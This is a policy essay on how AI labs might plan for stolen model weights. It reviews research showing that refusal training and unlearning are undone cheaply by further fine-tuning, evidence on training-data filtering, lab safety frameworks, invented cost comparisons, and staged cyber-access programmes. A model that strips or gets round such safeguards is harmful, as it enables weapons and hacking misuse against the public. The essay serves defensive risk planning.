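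Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

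### What carries over to a closed model

A lab can use the same method on a model it means to keep secret. The gpt-oss result is little reassurance about such a model, because gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model OpenAI was already selling. Closed models have since become far better at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra was the first model the company planned to release that met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one internal test, Astra found and exploited two such flaws without being asked to look for them.

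OpenAI could release gpt-oss partly because similar open-weight models were already available, but a closed model won't have open-weight equivalents while its lead lasts. Tests may also need to assume a stronger attacker. A million dollars is a reasonable budget for a criminal group or a small company, but a state could spend more and might also bring its own weapons experts and secret data.

An open-weight developer can test just before release, but a thief may take the weights earlier, so a closed lab should run a first test during training and repeat it when the model changes substantially. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after material changes to a model's training data, training methods or tools. A closed lab should also occasionally retest old models, because a thief can give a stolen model tools that didn't exist when the lab first tested it.

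The test also creates a second model that could be stolen, and this one is more dangerous in a thief's hands than the original because it never refuses and has been trained on the harmful task. OpenAI kept its altered version of gpt-oss private. A lab that keeps its weights private should guard such a version at least as strictly as its best model, and delete it when the testing is over.

### How well built-in safeguards survive

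Trained refusals are the weakest built-in safeguard. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Later models have not done much better. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly each one then answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Hossain and colleagues set that limit on lost knowledge because careless tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help, and a lab's own test needs the same check.

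Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but it seems mostly to hide that knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained nine versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights, each protected by a different unlearning or tamper-resistance method. Before retraining, they scored 20% to 34% on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing gets 25%. With a suitable training setting, all nine reached at least 61% within an average of 70 training steps or fewer.

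Some newer methods hold up better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a method that kept a model with seven billion weights at 36% on the same kind of test after an attacker retrained it on 60 samples, compared with 63% under the standard method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports progress, and notes that earlier methods let attackers recover more than 88% of the lost knowledge. These are real gains, but 60 samples is a very small attack, and a thief with a server could use thousands in a weekend.

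Tamper-resistant training has the more modest aim of making further training slow and expensive. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which have to be smaller where the model's error curves sharply. In the best case that Rosati and colleagues analyse, the number of steps grows with the square root of this curvature, so making it 100 times sharper means about ten times as many steps. They built a defence that increases this curvature without changing the model's answers, but proved that an attacker who understands this defence, or any of a broad class like it, can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. The extra expense is modest for a rival company or a state.

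Such defences also tend to prove weaker than claimed when other people test them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best result under independent attack is several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The best evidence for a lasting safeguard comes from models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biology relevant to weapons. The filter searched for suspicious terms and could pass flagged documents to a small AI model to review. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the strictest version removed about 8% of the documents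 in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biology test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

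This is a strong result by the standards of the field, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. If the price rose in proportion to model size, the same training might cost about $15,000 for a model with a trillion weights. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could spend over 60 times that, and O'Brien and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the safeguard would withstand an attack on that scale.

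The filtered models could also use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Adding circuit-breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it. A model that can connect many papers might still be a real help, however.

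Research in 2026 has mostly been encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Restoring the missing knowledge took up to 13 times as much retraining as undoing a leading unlearning method. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is promising for frontier models, although those are hundreds of times larger than the largest model tested.

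*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in specialised biology models with up to three billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was again stronger in larger models.

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, take this as a sign that filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. Halving a large dataset can still leave most of the relevant knowledge in it. They also doubt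 how well filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model could lack much of virology and still be useful, but it would be a poor programmer if it knew nothing about software flaws.

### What it costs to run the weights

Weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 15 of them. Running the model takes additional memory, so a thief might rent three servers of eight chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $52,000 a month. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size would reduce its quality somewhat, but would let it run on one server for about $17,000 a month.

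Retraining the whole model takes roughly eight times as much memory as running it, because the usual method stores several extra numbers for every weight. This requires about 15 servers, which cost $60,000 a week, so a million dollars would pay for around 16 weeks. Methods that change only a small part of the model need little more hardware than running it does.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. On these figures, the computing requirements alone would stop a lone amateur but not a successful ransomware gang. Expertise may be the bigger obstacle, because keeping a very large model running across several servers takes skill.

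Both obstacles shrink after a leak. A capable team can publish a smaller version with the safeguards removed, or keep the weights and sell access to other criminals, who then need no servers or skill of their own. It can also use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities into a much smaller one. A lab that relies on its model being too big to run is therefore assuming that no capable team will do this work for others.

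### A worked assessment

Suppose a lab has a closed two-terabyte model, Model X, that is good at hacking and biology, though the lab filtered virology out of its training data. The lab tests the model on 100 known software flaws and on a set of virology questions where guessing gets 25%. It gives Model X and the best open-weight model the same extra training, to avoid the unequal comparison in OpenAI's study. All the figures are invented.

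| Test | Model X as sold | Safeguards removed | After further training | Best open-weight model after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited in any way | 4 of 100 | 61 | 72 | 58 |
| Flaws that gave full control of the machine | 0 of 100 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Virology questions from memory | Refuses | 27% | 40% | 62% |
| Virology questions with papers supplied | Refuses | 64% | 68% | 67% |

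The lab considers a criminal group that holds a stolen copy of Model X and has experienced hackers, no biologists and $500,000 to spend. The group could run a shrunken version of the model for a year for about $200,000, so running costs aren't a reason to dismiss the threat.

The lab's filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, and the lab assumes that the model's refusals have been removed too. The only remaining safeguard is the model's lack of virology knowledge, and the group with the copy can make up for most of that by giving the model papers.

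The altered Model X exploited 14 more of the 100 flaws than the open-weight model did, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13, so it could be mostly luck. Model X also gained full control, the most damaging outcome, in 20 cases, against 2 for the open-weight model, and that gap is much too large to be luck. A group that could run Model X but not retrain it would still gain full control in 15 cases. In virology, Model X has no meaningful advantage over the open-weight model, and it does worse when answering from memory.

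A leak to this group would create an unacceptable hacking risk but add little risk in biology. The lab can't call Model X safe to lose, and as long as the gap in full control lasts, it depends on its security to keep the weights away from such groups. The biology result only compares Model X with the open-weight model, so if that model can already help someone make a weapon, Model X can too.

The answer is different for other holders. A rival company would mainly save development time, and would do little direct harm unless it published the weights. The lab should be much less sure about a state, which could supply its own virologists and spend far more on retraining. The 40% from memory therefore doesn't show what a state could reach. The conclusion about the criminal group will also go out of date. If a new open-weight model gains full control on 18 of the 100 flaws, losing Model X to that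 group would add little to what the group could already do, even though Model X would be as dangerous as before.

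## Deciding what to train, keep, release or withhold

By the time tests show that a stolen copy of a model would be dangerous, the model exists and somebody may already have taken it. A lab that treats a leak as likely therefore has to make most of its decisions earlier than a lab that expects to keep its weights secret, some of them before training begins. It also can't call a model safe just because it has decided not to sell it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published frontier safety policies that link dangerous capabilities to protections. All three policies call for stronger weight security as models become more capable, but they also allow the lab to do less if its rivals do less.

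### Training before the security is ready

A training run saves copies of the weights as it goes, so they can be stolen long before the model is released. A lab that trusts its secrecy can finish its security work by launch day, but one that expects a leak has to finish by the point in training when the model might become dangerous. It also has to predict that point, because it can't build isolated storage at short notice.

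OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to this rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and quotes the two levels in OpenAI's 2025 version. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra's hacking skills put it at the Critical level in September 2026, so it required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had tied the pace of the company's development to new safeguards, including more secure research environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead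 of the new monitoring at about 20%. The rules being rewritten are the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level, and it tests versions of a model during development. But the full assessment is due only before the model's first release outside the company, and by then a thief could have had a copy for months.

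Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier pause of several weeks that did follow incidents.

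According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Better classifiers don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy, so of the two delays, only the training delay helps prepare for a leak.

Waiting six weeks to create a model does little by itself. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the wait avoids a risk of about 0.6%. The benefit comes from the security work done in the meantime. If that work lowers the yearly chance to 4%, a model in service for two years has a 7.8% chance of leaking instead of 9.8%, and every other model on the same systems is safer too. Outsiders can't check whether security improved during the wait. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round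 of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made security a condition for continuing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. It replaced detailed lists of controls with outcomes to achieve, and said more clearly which attackers the stronger tier, ASL-3, had to stop.

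In May 2025, eight days before it first put ASL-3 into force, Anthropic narrowed that list of attackers. The list had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would get a model without its safeguards. It thought jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, were more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't change the risk much.

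This reasoning looks weak if a leak is likely. One insider who posts the weights online gives them to everyone with the computers to run them, and the lab can't undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The exclusion would make more sense if insiders only sold weights to buyers who kept them secret.

Anthropic removed the general condition in the third version, in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses development to build protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

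The split between what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and what it plans for itself matters most for weight security. It recommends roughly RAND's SL4 across the industry for a model that can stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, and for one that can replace the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. For itself, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in the weapons case. In the research case, it promises to fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and to log and analyse all critical development work, but it doesn't promise to reach a particular security level.

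Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to. These promises will rarely constrain Anthropic, because a lab seldom has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

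The four revisions since February have changed less. In April the company clarified that it may still pause when the policy doesn't require it, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons. In July it changed the threshold for automated research and limited who sees its fully unredacted risk reports.

The November delay therefore resembles what the 2023 policy would have required, except that Anthropic chose it. Under a fixed rule, outsiders would have known beforehand what standard the company had to meet before resuming. Johnson reports that Amodei says the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so the company judges its own progress. The July version of the policy was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

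### Google DeepMind's case for less than maximum security

Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each dangerous capability in February 2025. The April 2026 version adds a level called 2+, which combines RAND's SL2 with measures such as background checks and an insider-risk team to protect against insiders and well-funded criminals.

| Capability | Google DeepMind's recommendation | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
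|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons | Level 2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or better |
| Designing new weapons of this kind | No separate level | About SL4 | At least ASL-3 |
| Hacking that could cause severe harm | Level 2+ | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Speeding up AI research substantially | Level 3 | About SL4 once the pace doubles | Security research, no promised level |
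| Replacing whole teams of AI researchers | Level 4, if the whole field does the same | About SL4 | Security research, no promised level |

Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with hacking. But it argues that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society could cope with a theft. Defenders could use AI to fix flaws, and people and institutions could change their habits, which it calls "social adaptation".

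This argument already assumes that a leak could happen, and it is sound up to a point. If an open-weight model will have the same hacking skills in a few months, defenders have to adapt anyway, and SL4 gives them only those extra months. But somebody has to notice a theft before defenders can respond to it, and if a government steals the weights quietly, defenders have no reason to hurry. Adaptation is also slow. WannaCry, for example, spread two months after Microsoft released the patch. Level 2+ therefore seems defensible for a model a few months ahead of the open-weight ones, but much less so for a model two years ahead.

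The company's reasoning about biological weapons is weaker. It accepts that defences against some of them are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage. It still recommends only level 2+, because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. But those people could get the weights from a skilled group that stole them for its own reasons and then sold them or posted them online.

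Google DeepMind calls these levels minimums and says that its security may often exceed them. It may also accept a lower level if other public models are as capable and less well guarded, or if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

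### What to leave out and how many copies to keep

A lab that expects a leak to remove its external safeguards has a stronger reason to leave dangerous material out of training. It has to decide before pretraining, since removing knowledge afterwards works poorly. Filtering makes the model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who need a model that understands viruses. One solution is to train the main model on filtered data and build a separate specialist version for vetted scientists. A leak of the specialist version would still be dangerous, but the lab could run it at one or two sites instead of everywhere its products run. Anthropic lists classifiers, vetting, testing and security among its protections against weapons misuse, and of these only security would help against theft.

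Filtering training data is less effective against hacking, so a lab has to handle that danger mainly by limiting who can get the model while it is far ahead of other models and using that time to help defenders prepare.

The number of copies of a model's weights depends partly on product design. Because Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, every data centre that serves Fable also holds the more dangerous model. A lab could instead train a separate, weaker model for general sale, for instance by distilling its best one, then put the weaker weights on partners' clouds and keep the strongest at a few sites of its own. The separate model would cost more to develop and might be worse at ordinary work, so a lab that doesn't expect a leak has little reason to train one.

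Within each site, the lab can reduce the number of people who can copy the weights without stopping anyone from using the model. Anthropic (2026) published a plan for this in October 2024. Under the plan, the company would give researchers tools that don't require direct access to weights, grant access only temporarily, and plant fake weights that set off an alarm when anyone accesses them. The fake weights are particularly useful against thieves who are otherwise hard to detect.

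Labs also need to decide which old weights to keep. Anthropic keeps its retired models, and an offline archive makes that fairly safe. A lab has much less reason to keep partly trained versions, spare copies and models it altered for worst-case tests. It should decide based on what a copy can do rather than its age, since an old model may still be able to help with a biological weapon.

### Keeping a model internal

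A lab can also use a model without selling it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it was using both models heavily for programming, AI agent work and generating data. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but never means to sell. So Anthropic apparently withheld it for ordinary research reasons, not to contain a dangerous model.

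Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers and stops rivals from distilling it. The lab can also run it at fewer sites, which should somewhat lower the chance of a leak each year. But hundreds or thousands of employees may use the model every day, so its weights are kept in usable form on running machines, where hackers and insiders can reach them. Its theft would also be worse than that of a released model, because an unreleased model can stay ahead of others for longer and defenders haven't seen what it can do.

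Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies only partly account for the risk that an unreleased model could be stolen. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against weapons or hacking misuse only for release outside the company, but it also applies its security recommendations to further development, which is right if a thief can take an internal model. Anthropic's policy requires it to report on any internal model that significantly raises the risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't require a report on an unreleased model that is dangerous only because a thief could use it to make weapons, although Anthropic may choose to write one.

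Before a lab relies on limiting a model to internal use as a safety measure, it should know how capable the model is, which is getting harder to measure. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Amodei says the company has since delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

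### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has just finished a model with exceptional hacking skills and expects an open-weight model to match it in 12 months. The lab considers three plans for the year: sell access widely at once, use the model only internally, or keep the weights in an encrypted offline archive for six months while improving security, then sell access widely.

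If the weights leak, the lab expects $2 billion of harm for each month until the match, and none afterwards. On average, a leak comes halfway through the period in which the weights are exposed. The yearly chance of a leak is 4% with internal use and 6% with wide release, because wide release needs more sites. Security work during the delay halves the wide-release chance to 3% a year, or 1.5% over the remaining six months. The lab treats the risk of a leak from the archive as zero.

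| | Wide release now | Internal use only | Six-month delay, then wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the lab, its customers and defenders | $2,000m | $900m | $1,000m |
| Harm from misuse by customers | $300m | $0 | $150m |
| Chance of a leak during the year | 6% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Average months between a leak and the match | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected harm from a leak | $720m | $480m | $90m |
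| Benefit minus expected harm | $980m | $420m | $760m |

Wide release comes out ahead, but fairly small changes in the leak figures would make delay the better choice. Delay is better if a leak would do more than about $2.7 billion of harm a month, if the match takes longer than about 14 months, or if the yearly chance of a leak under wide release is above about 8%, assuming delay still halves that chance. At a 2% chance, wide release is better by a large margin, and at 10%, delay is better by $200 million.

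Raising the monthly harm or the time until the match never makes internal use the best choice. Raising the chance of a leak under wide release does, but only above about 29% a year if the internal chance stays at 4%. Internal use is also best if customer misuse would cost more than about $980 million a year, whether because the filters are poor or because the model is unusually easy to abuse. So a lab that mainly fears theft should prefer delay to internal use, at least if it can keep the weights offline while it waits. If it would run the model internally during the delay, it should add most of the internal leak risk to its estimate for delay.

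Using the same figures, an extra hosting site that raises the yearly chance of a leak by one percentage point adds about $120 million in expected harm, so its benefits should exceed that amount. Halving the chance of a leak for a model already on wide release is worth about $360 million a year.

The comparison has two weaknesses that better numbers wouldn't fix. Most of the harm falls on people outside the lab, while much of the benefit goes to the lab, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will release too early. The comparison also works badly for biological weapons, because a single event could cause more harm than all the other entries combined, and the danger doesn't end when an open-weight model matches the lab's. For these weapons, a lab should set a limit on the risk it will accept instead of weighing the risk against revenue.

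### When to publish the weights

Once an open-weight model is as capable as a lab's model, a leak of the lab's model does little further harm, so the lab could consider publishing the weights. Researchers could then study the model without the lab's permission, people who depend on it could keep using it after the lab stops selling it, and the lab would have one fewer model to guard.

A lab that wants to publish a model's weights later can set the conditions in advance. It should wait until an open-weight model matches its own on every dangerous skill when both have had the same extra training. Waiting a little longer would help, because the first model to match it may be less capable in practice than on tests. The lab should also check that the danger is acceptable in absolute terms, because one dangerous open model doesn't make a second any safer. If the published model shares weights with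 a restricted product, the lab has to assess the more dangerous product. It should also ask whether attackers could use the published weights to find jailbreaks that work on its newer models.

Some weights may never meet these conditions. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab should keep it offline or delete it, even if nobody would pay to use it any more.

The expectation of a leak doesn't justify publishing early. A leak may never happen, may come late, or may go only to a government that keeps its copy secret, whereas publication gives the weights to everyone on a known date. In the worked example, publishing on the first day would cause $24 billion of harm before the match, compared with $720 million in expected harm from a leak under wide release. Even if the chance of a leak were 20% a year, the expected harm from a leak would be a tenth of the harm from immediate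 publication.

### Objections to planning on a leak

Planning for a leak can strengthen the case for protecting weights, because a security team can use the calculation above to ask for a specific figure, which it couldn't do if the plan assumed no leak would happen. Critics may still reasonably worry that a company which expects to lose its weights will stop trying to protect them. Companies already justify lower security by pointing to things outside their control. Google DeepMind cites society's ability to adapt, and Anthropic cited the greater likelihood of jailbreaks when it stopped counting insiders. A lab can guard against this excuse by requiring anyone who argues that a model will leak anyway to estimate when it will leak and how much harm a delay would avoid.

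Anthropic argues that a developer which holds back alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning with made-up odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your own company moves fast, and 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome.

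A lead is worth little if somebody can steal it, as a common reply goes, but this supports less delay than it seems to. Suppose a theft would give a rival five months of progress and a security delay would take six weeks. Judged by lead time alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of such a theft by about 27 percentage points. If the yearly chance of theft is 10%, the delay would have to remove about two-thirds of the five-year risk, which six weeks of work probably can't do. The case for holding back therefore has to rest mainly on the harm a leak would do to other people.

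A better reply is that rivals don't always race ahead. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its hacking skills, and both companies paused some training. Six weeks is also short compared with the gaps Amodei describes, which rarely exceed a few months among American companies, or six to 12 months between American and Chinese models. But the policies themselves make a collective slowdown harder, because if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, though it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says its recommendations are of limited use unless the whole field adopts them.

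Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it is not worth it for Anthropic to race for the lead while setting a safety example, because this encourages other companies to race as well as to copy the example. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, losing some of the lead does less harm than Anthropic's argument assumes, at least when the company that takes the lead is about as careful as Anthropic.

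Strong security also slows research, because engineers need approval to reach weights or can't move them between data centres. Google DeepMind weighs this "cost to innovation" against higher security levels. A lab can limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only to models that are dangerous and far ahead, then relaxing them once open-weight models catch up. But a lab that leaves all its security work until it has a dangerous model will face a long delay.

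Security can also concentrate power, because it leaves fewer people able to see or use the strongest models. For example, Anthropic used to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has only been required to share them with at least 200 employees, because the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. The change may reduce leaks, but it also reduces the number of insiders who can spot a bad decision. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by recommending that, once AI can automate research, companies across the industry have controls that even their chief executives can't bypass.

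Outside scrutiny helps more. According to Johnson, Anthropic now hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, who have "employee-like access" to its models. They can test a model without being able to copy it, so their access needn't weaken the security of the weights.

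## Giving access in stages

A lab with a dangerous model can give a few selected users access first and widen the group over time, instead of selling it to everyone or keeping it internal. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with models that are good at hacking, so that people who defend software could use them before attackers had anything similar. A lab that expects its weights to leak has reason to do the same, but it should set an end date for each stage, start with the users whose work protects the most other people, and avoid handing out copies of the weights.

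The lab has to decide who gets access first, what they may do with the model, and how to check them. It also has to decide whether they use the model over the internet or get their own copy, and what will trigger the next stage.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In February 2019 it published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding little evidence of misuse.

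In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a reproduction of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks, although anyone could already download an equivalent. Each stage also released the weights, so OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn a model if people had misused it. The 2026 programmes avoid that problem because users reach the models through hosted services.

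### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme to give defenders access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, including by simulating attacks.

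Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. They could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without holding its weights. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but set no date for widening access. It said it would make models of this class generally available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

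On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, although AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic had presumably been close to finishing the safeguards for a while, but defenders can't plan around a condition that goes from unmet to met in a week.

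Glasswing members moved to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology filters lifted but the cyber filters on. So one set of weights can serve several groups with different permissions, which is cheap and flexible.

Soon afterwards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including American defenders. Anthropic later restored access in steps. The episode showed that honest users can also lose hosted access suddenly.

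In August Anthropic began letting more people benefit from Mythos 5 without being able to instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested patch, so customers can't ask for an exploit. But Anthropic's own scanning tool also returns detailed findings about flaws. The tool is meant for code the customer owns, and the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would stop someone from scanning an open-source project to learn how to attack it.

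Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for direct access under published rules. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software |
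| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers do this as their main work | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations in the upper two tiers must confirm that they run background checks, use only devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic. Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow no API keys at all. In April, intruders had a contractor's key for two weeks. A seven-day limit would have at least halved that time, unless they could also have fetched the replacement key.

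Members may use the models to serve customers if the members' own staff review the results, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the models directly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains that a request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Filters that judge only the request therefore block a good deal of legitimate work. OpenAI's pilot program verifies users and then relaxes the filters for them. In April, OpenAI expanded the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly checked users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less.

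OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but it wouldn't attack a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built a tool for attacking live sites and tested it on the practice server.

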